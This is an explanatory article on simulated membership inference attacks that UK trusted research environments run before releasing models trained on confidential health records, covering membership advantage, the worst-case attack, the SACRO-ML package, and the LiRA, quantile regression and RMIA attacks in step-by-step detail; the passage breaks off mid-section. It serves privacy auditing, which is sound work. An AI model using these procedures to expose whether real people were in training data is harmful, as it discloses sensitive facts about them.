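# Simulated privacy attacks on machine learning models before release: what membership advantage and related disclosure metrics measure

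## Why a trained model is tested for privacy before release

A simulated privacy attack is a test that the owner of a machine learning model, or an independent checker, runs before anyone outside can use the model. A machine learning model is a program that learns a task from example records. A computer adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the program's predictions fit those records. If the records are confidential, such as hospital files or tax returns, the finished model may carry traces of them. The tester acts as an attacker and measures how much of the confidential information an outsider could recover.

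Most such tests check only whether a given person's record was in the training data. The target model is the trained model to be released. A member is a record in its training data, and a non-member is any other record. A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell from the target model's behaviour whether a record is a member. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes these attacks as the primary tool for measuring how much a model leaks in practice.

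### How training leaves a trace

Training adjusts a model so that it makes fewer errors on its training records. The model learns some general patterns, such as older patients returning to hospital more often, which improve its predictions for new people too. It also learns details peculiar to the people in the training data. A model that learns too many of these details overfits, meaning it does very well on its training records and worse on new ones.

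A decision tree shows the mechanism. The tree sorts patients into groups, called leaves, by asking yes-or-no questions (over 60? diabetic?), and it bases its prediction for a new patient on what happened to the training patients in the same leaf. Common software allows a leaf to contain a single training patient, so the tree can keep splitting until nearly every training patient has their own leaf. For each of those patients, it then returns their real outcome with 100% confidence. A new patient who lands in the same leaf gets the same confident prediction, but it is sometimes wrong. An attacker who already knows someone's outcome can therefore compare it with the prediction, and a match is weak evidence that the person was in the training data.

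In other kinds of model, the difference may be only a slightly higher average confidence on training records. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, point out that people with exceptional characteristics are easier to target, because training fits a model with very many parameters to their unusual records too.

How much membership in the training data reveals about a person depends on what the people in that data have in common. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), usually known as the GRAIMATTER Green Paper, includes two detailed examples. In the first, a model predicts the outcome of cancer treatment. Its training data contains only cancer patients, so anyone who can show that a famous person is in the data has shown that the person had cancer. In the second, researchers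 build a model to help drug users at high risk of insolvency. An employment agency misuses it to work out that a job candidate was in the study, and does not invite the candidate to interview. Membership of a survey on educational outcomes would usually reveal much less.

These are demonstrations, not incidents. The GRAIMATTER team searched the literature in 2022 and found no data breach from a trained model, which it attributed to the field being young. The lack of reported breaches is weak evidence either way, because a model's owner cannot see attacks on a downloaded copy. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that membership attacks are unlikely to disclose sensitive information, partly because they are unreliable on good models that do not overfit. If that is right, an owner who relies too heavily on these attacks may make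 a useful model worse by adding protection it does not need.

### Why a checker cannot read a model as if it were a table

The best documented use of these tests is in the UK's trusted research environments (TREs), also called safe havens or secure data environments. These are secure facilities where approved researchers analyse confidential records. The records are pseudonymised, and the researchers have no internet access and cannot copy anything out themselves. An output checker reviews whatever they want to take with them and decides whether it may leave.

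Many TREs organise their safeguards under the Five Safes, a framework by the economist Felix Ritchie of the University of the West of England. The five are safe projects (approved and for public benefit), safe people (trained and authorised researchers), safe data (de-identified and limited to what the project needs), safe settings (which prevent unauthorised use) and safe outputs (which disclose no personal data).

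Statistical disclosure control means checking outputs and altering them so that they do not reveal facts about individuals. The methods are well established for ordinary statistics. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of a table from which a reader could learn that a single female accountant from Cornwall has died of a new Covid variant. Someone who knew her could recognise her, but a checker can see the count of one and ask the researcher to merge or remove the cell. Regression coefficients need far less attention because each one reflects everybody in the data and, in practical situations, does not reveal any single record.

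Ritchie and colleagues compare a trained model to a very large regression and explain where the comparison fails. A large statistical model might have a hundred coefficients or slightly more, while a machine learning model can have millions of parameters, typically in a binary file that nobody can read. Some models, such as support vector machines and nearest neighbour classifiers, also store some of their training records because they need them to make predictions. Ritchie and colleagues print the saved description of one very simple model, which includes all four of its training observations.

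Stored records and learned traces need different checks. A checker who knows where to look can find stored records without attacking the model. *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* presents three worked examples, drawn from experience at the PIONEER TRE, in which patient data could leave the environment inside routine outputs, including saved machine learning objects. File size and format did not reliably indicate the risk, and automated detection was not enough.

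The GRAIMATTER team found that a person cannot tell whether a model is disclosive by looking at it. *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) sorts models by the type of output they produce, and for some of these groups simulated attacks are the only way to estimate the risk. This testing is slow, but a machine learning project tends to end in one definitive model, whereas a statistician may produce many regressions in a single project. Ritchie and colleagues expect releases to be rare enough for a trusted research environment (TRE) to review each in detail.

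### What the attacker can see and what the tester knows

With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its predictions, as the user of a web service does. With white-box access, the attacker can also inspect the model's internal structure and parameters. DARE UK's Green Paper also includes some knowledge of the training data in its definition of white-box access. The form of release largely determines which kind of access an outsider gets. If a TRE releases the model file, everyone who obtains it has white-box access. The TRE can instead keep the file on a server and limit who may query the model and how often.

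The TRE holds the training data, so it knows which records are members, which an outside attacker normally does not. For non-members, it needs held-out data, meaning records from the same source that were not used to build the target model. DARE UK recommends that the TRE set some records aside at the start of a project and never give them to the research team, because the researchers might otherwise use them while building the model, and they could no longer serve as non-members.

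Suppose that the tester runs an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and that the attack flags some of each as members:

| | Flagged as members | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, here 600 out of 1,000, or 0.6. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, here 400 out of 1,000, or 0.4. The difference between them, 0.2, is the membership advantage.

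Neither the TPR nor the FPR means much alone. An attack that flags every record as a member has a TPR of 1, but its FPR is also 1, so it doesn't distinguish members from non-members. Tossing a coin for each record doesn't either, and gives about 0.5 for both rates. If a decision tree is right about every training patient and about 85% of new ones, an attacker who flags every correct prediction catches all the members, but with an FPR of about 0.85.

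### From the first attacks to SACRO-ML

Researchers were attacking models some years before TREs had any routine for checking them. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart showed that an attacker could infer aspects of the training data from a model's confidence values. In 2017 Reza Shokri, Marco Stronati, Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov published *Membership inference attacks against machine learning models*, which tested whether an attacker could tell if a given record was a member of a model's training data. They trained imitations of the target model on records they knew, and used them to learn how a model's output differs between members and non-members. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still cites the 2017 paper.

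TREs were slower to respond. Researchers interviewed staff at 14 TREs in the UK and 6 abroad and found no mature process at any of them for checking machine learning models. DARE UK (Data and Analytics Research Environments UK), a publicly funded programme for research on sensitive data, then funded the GRAIMATTER project. The project's Green Paper of September 2022 recommends that TREs run attack simulations on models before release, train staff to do so and charge projects for the work.

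*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free package of Python tools written by members of the same team. The SafeModel part works during development and warns researchers about risky settings, such as the one that allows a single patient per leaf. The Attacks part runs simulated attacks on the finished model and writes a report for the output checker. The current version, 2.0.1 (September 2026), offers several membership attacks, an attack on missing attributes, and "structural" checks, which need little computation and can indicate problems before anyone starts the attacks that need more. Some attacks need only a file of the model's predicted probabilities, so a checker can use them on a model written in another programming language.

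General toolkits already existed. ML Privacy Meter comes from Shokri's research group, TensorFlow Privacy is Google's library for training models with privacy guarantees, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began at IBM, covers many sorts of attack on models besides privacy attacks. Smith and colleagues doubt that any of them alone meets a TRE's needs, for four reasons:

- Most are specific to certain types of model, and it takes considerable expertise to run them and understand the metrics.
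- A TRE cannot control which attacks people use on a model after release. It needs an upper bound on future risk as well as results for the attacks of today.
- The field has concentrated on average risk, whereas output checkers think about individuals, as when they check each cell of a table.
- Output checkers also look for data that researchers have included by accident, and they need information about risk to arrive within their normal workflow, not as a separate job that causes delay.

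Smith and colleagues describe a gap that their own package, SACRO-ML, is meant to fill, and they report no side-by-side trial of the tools. Their points about future attacks and about individuals follow from how a TRE works, so they hold regardless of who makes them. Their complaint about expertise applies to SACRO-ML too. At a webinar held by DARE UK (2026), the Eastern England Secure Data Environment, which had adopted the package, reported long runtimes, a complex setup and little indication of how far an assessment had got.

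### Who releases models, and who tests them

Published figures cover the size of the sector in more detail than its use of models. DARE UK's *UK Sensitive Data Research Infrastructure Landscape Review 2025* (2026) drew on a survey of 63 organisations that together support nearly 7,000 research projects a year. Of the 63, 48 identified as trusted research environments (TREs). Access to graphics processors and other AI computing, which provide the means to train large models, has spread quickly, from under half of environments in 2023 to 70% in DARE UK's *Understanding the TRE landscape* (2025). DARE UK's announcement of the full review lists AI model training among the methods that TREs increasingly support, but gives no count of models released or tested.

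Policies differ sharply between bodies. UK LLC (2025), which links health and other records to the UK's long-running population studies, lets no AI model leave its TRE under any circumstances, because participants' data might be embedded in the model's parameters. Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* also forbids export, and the organisation will not approve projects that aim to export a model. Both bodies say their rules are under review. A ban removes the need for a test, but it also prevents researchers elsewhere from reproducing the results with the model itself and clinics from using it.

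Other facilities allow release after a simulated attack. At the University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC), a technical expert with white-box access attacks the model under worst-case assumptions and reports the risk in figures, according to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. HIC reserves the right to refuse release. Eastern England SDE (2026) published a procedure in March under which researchers document and submit their model, and output checkers use SACRO-ML results to decide whether to release it, request revisions or refuse release.

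The Eastern England procedure came out of a trial programme in which, according to DARE UK, more than ten TREs tried out new tools between February 2025 and March 2026. Several of the projects dealt mainly with analysis across more than one TRE, so that total is a poor guide to how much model testing took place. Even for Eastern England, the public record is ambiguous. DARE UK's project page, *VISTA*, reports that the team "exported outputs from AI and machine learning models", which does not necessarily mean that it exported a whole model.

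Guidance is now further developed than the evidence on practice. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives TREs 28 statements covering a project from design to release, and promotes adversarial testing before release. It also proposes sorting projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do, so that a TRE with few specialists can focus them on the models that most need their attention.

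## How a simulated attack is set up and run

DARE UK recommends that TREs run a simulation known as the worst-case attack. The tester has the target model's outputs for its real training records and for held-out records, along with the correct label for each, which is far more information than an outsider would have. DARE UK accepts that this is unrealistic, since anyone who already holds the training data has no reason to attack the model. The simulation tests whether the outputs differ at all between members and non-members.

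### The worst-case attack, step by step

Suppose that researchers have trained a model on the records of 1,000 patients to predict who will survive a hospital stay, and that the TRE has 1,000 held-out records. The attack then has five steps:

1. The tester passes the 1,000 training records through the target model and saves the predicted probabilities, such as 93% for survival and 7% for death.
2. The tester does the same with the 1,000 held-out records.
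3. The tester puts all the outputs into one table and labels each row "member" or "non-member". The table contains the probabilities and the labels, but no details about the patients.
4. The tester uses half of the table to train a second model, the attack classifier, to predict the label from the probabilities.
5. The tester runs the attack classifier on the other half and compares its answers with the true labels, which gives the TPR, the FPR and the other metrics.

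In DARE UK's version, the attack classifier is a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The tester has to score it on rows it wasn't trained on, because a random forest with ordinary settings can classify nearly all of its training rows correctly even if the labels are random. A score on the training rows would measure how well the attack classifier had memorised them rather than anything about the target model.

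The software differs slightly from the 2022 description. According to the settings in SACRO-ML's *Worst Case Attack*, the package runs the attack ten times by default, splitting the table differently each time, and keeps 20% of the rows for testing instead of half. In the example, the attack classifier would learn from 1,600 rows and be tested on 400. Training on more rows should make the attack stronger, but testing on fewer makes each result noisier. The ten runs smooth out some of that noise, but they cannot measure how much the result would change if the researchers had trained the target model on a different sample of patients, because all ten use the same target model.

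The package also runs the attack on artificial predictions. By default, these have no real difference between members and non-members, so the checker can see what results chance produces.

The documents describe the same procedure but classify it differently. DARE UK calls the attack white-box because it needs the training data, while SACRO-ML's explanatory page *Worst Case Attack* (not the settings page of the same name) calls it black-box because it needs only predictions from the model.

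### Where the non-members come from

The held-out records come from the TRE because the researchers' own test set may have influenced the final model. Researchers may try hundreds of settings and keep the ones that do best on the test set. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) avoids this problem by dividing each dataset into three parts, one to train the target model, one to measure its accuracy, and one to serve as non-members in the attack.

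If some of the supposed non-members were in the training data, the attack will understate the risk. In the earlier example, the TPR was 0.6, the FPR was 0.4 and the advantage was 0.2. If half of the supposed non-members are really members, the attack flags 60% of that half and 40% of the rest, so the measured FPR rises to 0.5 and the advantage falls to 0.1, even though the model leaks as much as before.

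Held-out records from a different source can make the target model appear to leak more about membership than it does. If the training patients all came from one hospital and the held-out patients from another, the model might be less confident about the second hospital's patients simply because they are different. The attack classifier would pick up that difference in confidence, and the tester would mistake it for evidence that the model reveals membership.

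In health data, one patient may have many rows, for example one for each admission. If four of a patient's admissions are in the training data and the fifth is in the held-out data, the fifth is a poor example of an unseen record, because the model was trained on the same patient. DARE UK therefore tells TREs to find out how the researchers will turn the data into rows, and to hold out all of a person's rows together. The TRE also needs to know which of the rows it handed over were used in training. DARE UK leaves open, for further research, whether the TRE should choose the held-out people at random and select a new set for each project.

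The SACRO-ML documentation asks for a large amount of held-out data, ideally 30 to 50% of the original dataset, and advises against using the attacks with less than 20%. One dataset that Preen and Smith use covers 1,177 heart failure patients in intensive care. A TRE that followed the advice would hold back at least 235 of them, and ideally between about 350 and 590. For a rare disease, holding back that share of the data could make the difference between a useful model and a poor one. DARE UK recognises this conflict between testing a model and training it well, and suggests research into whether artificial records could replace real ones.

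DARE UK also advises TRE staff to run the model on the held-out data before any attack and compare its accuracy with the figure the researchers reported. If the model's accuracy is much lower on the held-out data, that is a sign of overfitting, and staff should discuss it with the researchers before going further. For both this check and the attack, the researchers have to provide the model in a standard open format, the complete training code, and a description of how they prepared each input.

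### Attackers who do not have the training data

Without a list of members to learn from, an outside attacker can train a shadow model, an imitation of the target model like those in the 2017 paper by Shokri and colleagues. DARE UK compared the worst-case attack with three scenarios of this kind, which take their names from Ahmed Salem, lead author of the 2018 paper *ML-Leaks*. They differ in the data available to the attacker:

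| Scenario | What the attack classifier learns from |
|---|---|
| Salem 1 | A shadow model built with held-out records from the target model's own dataset |
| Salem-synth | A shadow model built with artificial records that imitate that dataset |
| Salem 2 | A shadow model built with an unrelated public dataset on breast cancer |
| Worst case | The target model's own outputs for its training data and held-out data |

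In each Salem scenario, the attacker trains the shadow model on half of the available records and keeps the other half as non-members. The attacker then collects the shadow model's probabilities for both halves, trains an attack classifier to tell them apart, and applies it to the target model's outputs. This works to the extent that the two models' outputs differ between members and non-members in similar ways. Even unrelated data can help somewhat, as in Salem 2, because the attack classifier receives only probabilities, and overconfidence about training records may look much the same in a breast cancer model and a model of hospital deaths.

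DARE UK helped all three attackers by always using a shadow model of the same type and with the same settings as the target model. A real attacker could plausibly know these details, since researchers often publish them with their results.

The team split each of several open tabular health datasets into three equal parts, one to train the target model, one for the shadow model and one for testing. They repeated the split five times. They tried seven types of classifier (AdaBoost, decision tree, random forest, logistic regression, support vector classifier, a differentially private version of the support vector classifier, and XGBoost), with between 12 and 3,840 target models for each, for a total of 1,066,950 runs. The published results leave out target models that predicted poorly, which makes sense because nobody would want to release them.

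On average, the worst-case attack gave the highest, and so most cautious, estimates of risk. DARE UK plotted the worst-case attack's results against those of Salem 1 for membership advantage and two other metrics. Many cases showed a risk under the worst-case attack but not under Salem 1, and none showed the reverse. Salem 2 did slightly worse than Salem 1 in some cases.

DARE UK concludes that releasing a model that only the worst-case attack flags would be dangerous, because the weakness exists even if current attackers cannot exploit it. This is a reasonable policy for a body that cannot recall a model after release, but the experiment shows only that such a model gives different outputs for members and non-members. It is unknown whether an outsider without the labels will ever learn to use that difference.

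### Whether the worst case is an upper bound

All four scenarios use the same kind of attack classifier on the same kind of input. The million runs therefore show how the result changes with the attacker's knowledge of the data, but not how it would change with a better attack method. This matters because TREs need an upper bound on future risk and would like to use the worst-case result for it.

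Preen and Smith argue for running the test with the real training data and real held-out data. New attacks appear so quickly that no TRE could keep up with them all. But earlier research found that membership attacks succeed more often as the attacker becomes less uncertain about the training data, so removing that uncertainty altogether should give an estimate of the upper bound on attack success.

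The argument is sound about the data, but an attack's success also depends on how the attacker uses that data. The earlier decision tree, with one training patient in each leaf, is a counterexample. An attacker who flags every correctly predicted patient as a member has a membership advantage of about 0.15 against it. But the tree makes every prediction with 100% confidence, right or wrong, and by default the attack classifier in SACRO-ML receives only the probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest. Every row in its table is the same, 100% and 0%, for members and non-members alike, so the worst-case attack finds nothing.

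SACRO-ML has an optional setting that adds whether each prediction was correct to the attack classifier's inputs, which could allow the attack to detect the difference. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sacro-ml*, a copy of the project's release notes, dates the option to version 1.0.2. It is off by default, so a checker who relies on the defaults may get a lower figure than a simple attack by hand would give.

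The attack classifier applies the same rule to everyone, so it can miss patients whose records strongly affect the model's output. A model might be 95% confident about an easily predicted patient whether or not her record was in the training data. For a patient with a rare combination of conditions, it might be 80% confident if trained with her record and 55% confident if trained without it. An attack classifier that has learned to associate high confidence with membership may well call this second patient a non-member even when her record was used, because 80% is low compared with the 95% typical of everyone else.

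The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) avoids this by comparing each record's result with those of shadow models trained with and without that record. It would compare her 80% with the 55% expected if she were not in the data. Preen and Smith make the same criticism of early attacks based on confidence alone, because a good model will be confident about typical records even if it was not trained on them.

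The SACRO-ML documentation warns that the usual accuracy metrics do not show whether the attack can confidently identify any particular members. Its example is a dataset that includes the only two people in a region with a certain rare disease, who could be at high risk even if the overall risk estimate is low. It recommends LiRA for a more comprehensive check. In 2022, DARE UK wrote that the worst-case attack "does guarantee (as much as possible)" that a released model is safe. The SACRO-ML documentation now says that the attack "aims to ensure" this.

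Better metrics would solve only part of the problem. A checker who looks at the highest-scored records instead of the average will miss the patient with the rare combination if the attack classifier gave her a low score.

Direct evidence is lacking on how often LiRA finds a risk that the worst-case attack misses. DARE UK's comparison of scenarios did not include LiRA. Preen and Smith ran LiRA on about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings, with 100 shadow models for each attack, but did not also run the worst-case attack. Comparing the two attacks on the same target models would be valuable and would have added little computation to their study, since the worst-case attack needs no shadow models.

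A high result from the worst-case attack is good evidence that a model responds differently to its training records than to other records, but a low result means only that one attack classifier, with one set of inputs, found no difference. A TRE can also combine ideal data with a record-by-record method. Preen and Smith ran LiRA with the known training records and unseen records from the same dataset, which gave it the same advantage over an outsider's attack. The main obstacle is training 50 to 100 extra models, which takes little computation for a decision tree but may be prohibitive for a large neural network.

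### The release request in SACRO-ML

In the design that DARE UK published in 2022, attacks were one part of a check that began before training. Researchers would replace common model types with SafeModel versions, which work in much the same way but compare the researcher's settings with a file of rules that the TRE controls. DARE UK's example file requires at least five training records in each leaf of a decision tree. For a random forest, it also requires that each tree learn from a random sample of the records.

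If a researcher asks for a single record per leaf, SafeModel warns them and can change the setting to five. The researcher may override the change, but the output checker will learn of it. After training, SafeModel saves a copy of the model's settings and main components. For trees and forests, it also calculates the size of the smallest group of records that the model treats alike.

The saved copy is used to detect tampering. Someone could train a model with risky settings and then edit the settings to look safe, without changing the trees already built. DARE UK reproduces the report on one such random forest. After training, somebody had raised the minimum number of records per leaf from 2 to 10 and switched on the random sampling. All the final settings were within the recommended ranges, but the comparison with the saved copy revealed both edits, and the recommendation was "Do not allow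 release".

When the model is ready, the researcher calls the function request_release. It repeats the check on the settings and looks for changes since training, including changes to a forest's trees or a neural network's weights. In the 2022 version, it then ran a worst-case membership attack, a worst-case attack on missing attributes, and LiRA. The results go into a file that people and programs can read, along with the researcher's name, the model type, any warnings, and a recommendation with the reason for it. In DARE UK's example, even a model with no warnings gets only a recommendation to put the file through the next step of the checking procedure, and the output checker still makes the decision.

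SACRO-ML's *Base Class* documentation for version 1.4.0 lists the worst-case membership and attribute attacks, but not LiRA, as part of the release request. The release request function runs those attacks only if the researcher supplies the dataset information along with the model. Without that information, the researcher can still produce a release report that contains a reassuring line about the settings but no attack results. A checker who receives a report should therefore look for the attack results first.

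SACRO-ML still includes LiRA as a separate attack, and the introductory example for version 2.0.1 runs it with 100 shadow models. That version also offers a quantile regression attack, which sets a separate threshold for each record. This is another way to avoid applying one rule to every record.

SafeModel now covers fewer types of model. In 2022 it included a version for neural networks that required researchers to use differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. According to Ecosyste.ms, the developers removed that version in release 1.2.3, then added support for PyTorch, a popular toolkit for neural networks, in release 1.3.0. The SafeModel types listed in the 1.4.0 documentation (SACRO-ML's *Attacks*) are decision trees, random forests and support vector classifiers. A checker can therefore attack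 a PyTorch network, but SafeModel has no ready-made version to warn the researcher about the network's settings beforehand.

TREs have taken on more of the work. In *SACRO*, Smith, Preen and colleagues (2023) describe tools that coordinate the attacks on a model after a researcher asks to take it out, then produce a report and recommendation for TRE staff. They also wrote scripts to handle the different forms in which researchers hand over their models and data. This arrangement seems better because the person who wants the model released does not decide which attacks to run.

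### What the simulation cannot test

Simulated attacks are unnecessary for models that store training records. One of DARE UK's case studies uses a support vector machine to predict whether patients admitted to hospital will survive. A support vector machine finds a boundary between two groups, here survivors and non-survivors, and stores the training records that lie nearest to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

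The model performed well, and the researchers asked to export it for use in hospitals. TRE staff inspected the file and found exact copies of 441 of the 798 original patient records. They asked the researchers to remove the records, but the model would not work without them. The remaining options were for the researchers to build a different type of model or a differentially private version of this one, or for the TRE to keep the file on its own server and limit queries. DARE UK based the case on a real dataset that was already public and anonymised, so no patient was at risk. It adds that a conversation at the planning stage would have avoided the problem.

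A worst-case attack on this model could easily have given a low figure, because it uses only the predicted probabilities, which might be much the same for members and non-members. Yet anyone with the file could read more than half of the training data directly. According to SACRO-ML, its attacks are not intended for such models, which include support vector classifiers, nearest neighbour models, Gaussian processes and self-organising maps. In 2022 SafeModel did not let users build a nearest neighbour model, and it replaced the ordinary support vector classifier with a differentially private one. DARE UK notes that this kind of protection makes predictions less accurate.

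Records can also end up in a model file by accident. The glm() function in R, a programming language for statistics, stores the training data in the saved model by default. DARE UK recommends that staff read the training code and compare the size of the model file with that of the training data, since the model should normally be far smaller. This would catch the R example, but the cases from the PIONEER TRE show that file size is not generally reliable. The checker has to know what each type of model stores and look for it before starting an attack.

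SACRO-ML's attacks cover classification models, which assign records to categories. According to its documentation, these models should return numbers, not just yes or no. SACRO-ML does not cover models that predict a quantity, such as the length of a hospital stay, or models that write text.

For images and free text, the meaning of membership is unclear. DARE UK points out that, under the current definition, a perfect attack would label a scan a non-member if someone had changed a single pixel. The same would be true of a patient's record if one decimal place of their body mass index had changed. Neither change would protect the patient, so a test that looks only for exact matches can miss attacks in which the attacker has a slightly different version of someone's record and still learns that the person was in the data.

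Finally, the simulation tests only one version of one model. Models go out of date as hospitals change, so researchers will want to release new versions trained on more recent patients. An outsider who has both versions can compare their predictions for the same person, and a large change may suggest that the person's record was added to the training data for the new version. Simulating an attack on the new version alone would not test for this. DARE UK lists regular model updates among the subjects that need more research.

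## How an attacker scores a record and chooses a threshold

In every membership inference attack, the attacker gives each record x a membership score s(x), which should be higher for members, and declares the record a member if s(x) is above a threshold τ. Attacks differ mainly in how they calculate the score, but the choice of threshold can change the result just as much.

### The recruitment example

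DARE UK's invented case of the employment agency is a simple attack of this kind. The agency has a copy of a model that predicts insolvency among drug users. Some participants had said publicly that they were in the study, so the agency could compare the model's output for them with its output for other people:

| | Predicted probability of insolvency |
|---|---|
| In the study | John 75.0%, Angela 75.0%, Ashley 74.9%, Tyler 74.9%, Elizabeth 25.0%, Jason 24.9% |
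| Not in the study | Megan 50.8%, Thomas 50.1%, Christina 50.0%, Jose 50.0%, Brittany 49.9%, Nicholas 49.8% |

The distance of the predicted probability from 50% is a good score here. It is about 25 percentage points for every participant and at most 0.8 for everyone else, so any threshold between 1 and 24 points separates the two groups perfectly. Real models rarely separate people this cleanly. The predicted probability itself would be a much worse score, because a threshold of 60% would identify four of the six participants but miss Elizabeth and Jason, whose probabilities are low.

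### Confidence and loss

The agency is using the model's confidence, which is the predicted probability of the more likely outcome. A 25% chance of insolvency is a 75% chance of staying solvent, so the model's confidence is the same for Elizabeth and John.

MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Data Privacy and Security* describe several scores that need no extra models, including confidence and entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible outcomes. An attacker can calculate both scores without knowing the person's actual outcome.

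An attacker who knows the true outcome can use the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that outcome. If a model gives a patient a 93% chance of survival, the loss is 0.07 if she survived and 2.66 if she died. Training reduces the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests membership. A confident prediction that is wrong suggests that the model has not seen the record, and an attacker who looked only at confidence would miss this.

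These scores are much better at identifying non-members than members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested the loss attack on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was correct about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members.

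Easily predicted records are the problem here, as they are for the worst-case attack. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), most attacks of this type cannot reliably distinguish a non-member that is easy to predict from a member that is hard to predict.

### A trained attack classifier

The attacker can train a classifier to recognise outputs typical of members, as in the worst-case attack, and use the classifier's output as the score instead of choosing a formula. Given the agency's data, a classifier could learn to flag values near 25% and 75% without being programmed to measure the distance from 50%.

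This flexibility helps only a little at low error rates, because the classifier still applies one rule to every record. Carlini and colleagues compared attacks on CIFAR-10, setting each attack's threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members. The loss attack caught 0.0% of members, to one decimal place, and a classifier trained on the outputs of shadow models, in the style of the 2017 attack by Shokri and colleagues, caught 0.3%. Using a separate threshold for each type of object in the photographs didn't help at such low error rates. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), introduced in the same paper, caught 8.4%.

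### LiRA: comparing a record with itself

LiRA compares the target model with shadow models trained with and without the record, in four steps:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random halves of the available data, so that about half of the models have trained on any given record.
2. For the record in question, the attacker takes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the true outcome, and transforms it to log(p/(1−p)).
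3. The attacker fits one normal distribution (a bell curve) to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. The attacker transforms the target model's probability in the same way and divides the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve.

If z is the target model's transformed value, the score is therefore

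Λ = f(z; μ_in, σ_in) / f(z; μ_out, σ_out),

where f is the normal density and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve.

The attacker transforms the probabilities because they bunch up just below 100%, where a normal distribution fits them badly. The transformation turns 99% into 4.6 and 99.9% into 6.9, and the resulting values for a single record are roughly normally distributed.

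Suppose that the target model gives 98.9% to the true outcome of two patients, one typical and one with an unusual history. The transformed value is 4.5 for both, and all the curves have a standard deviation of 1:

| | Mean with the record | Mean without it | Target model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual patient | 4.0 (98.2%) | 2.0 (88.1%) | 4.5 (98.9%) | about 20 |
| Typical patient | 4.6 (99.0%) | 4.4 (98.8%) | 4.5 (98.9%) | 1 |

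For the unusual patient, 4.5 is 0.5 away from the "with" mean and 2.5 away from the "without" mean. The ratio is e^((2.5² − 0.5²)/2) = e³, so a value of 4.5 is about 20 times as likely from a model trained with her record as from one trained without it. For the typical patient, 4.5 is exactly halfway between the two means, so the ratio is 1 and the model's 98.9% confidence is no evidence either way. A confidence or loss attack would give both patients the same score.

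The odds of membership depend on both the ratio and how common members are among the people the attacker tests, so a ratio of 20 does not by itself mean odds of 20 to 1.

The attack uses a ratio because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics. For any given false positive rate (FPR), no test catches more members than one that sets a threshold on the ratio of the two likelihoods. LiRA only approximates this test, since it uses only one number from the model and assumes bell curves, so a better attack may exist.

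Carlini and colleagues also added the parts of LiRA one at a time. On CIFAR-10, with the FPR at 0.1%, giving each record its own threshold raised the share of members caught from 0.0% to 1.7%. The transformation and the bell curves together raised it to 5.6%. Querying the model with shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph raised it to 8.4%, but a patient's record in a table has no obvious equivalent of a mirror image.

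LiRA can work even when the attacker has incomplete knowledge of the target model. In the same study, it worked just as well when the shadow models were trained on entirely different photographs from the same source, and nearly as well when their design differed slightly from the target's. It identified fewer members when the photographs came from a different source.

The full version needs shadow models trained on the record the attacker is testing. An "offline" version uses only models trained without it, and measures how unlikely the target model's confidence would be if the record were not a member. For a non-member, confidence would reach 4.5 or more only 0.6% of the time with the unusual patient's record, but 46% of the time with the typical patient's. Carlini and colleagues found the offline version only slightly weaker than the full one, but *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference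 Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) found that it was often close to guessing on models that did not overfit.

### Quantile regression and RMIA

Two later attacks try to keep LiRA's record-by-record comparison without training so many models.

*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) describes an attack that doesn't use shadow models. The attacker runs known non-members through the target model and trains a second model on the results. For any record, this second model predicts a threshold, which is the level of confidence that only a small share of similar non-members, say 1%, would exceed.

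In the discussion of the worst-case attack, the target model's confidence was 95% for an easily predicted patient and 80% for one with a rare combination of conditions. The attack might set a threshold of 98% for the first patient and 70% for the second, and so flag only the second. Its weakness is that it has to learn what is normal for a rare patient from similar non-members, and there may be very few of them.

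Membership inference results can vary widely between datasets. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* lists a true positive rate of 27.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but only 0.18% on CIFAR-10, barely better than the 0.1% expected from guessing.

The robust membership inference attack (RMIA), from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023), compares the record with other people's records. The attacker calculates how much more probable the record is under the target model than under a few reference models, which are shadow models by another name. The attacker then does the same for many records drawn from the general population. For record x and population record z, the comparison is

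LR(x, z) = [Pr(x | target) / Pr(x)] / [Pr(z | target) / Pr(z)],

where the reference models supply Pr(x) and Pr(z). The score is the share of population records for which this ratio reaches a chosen level, γ.

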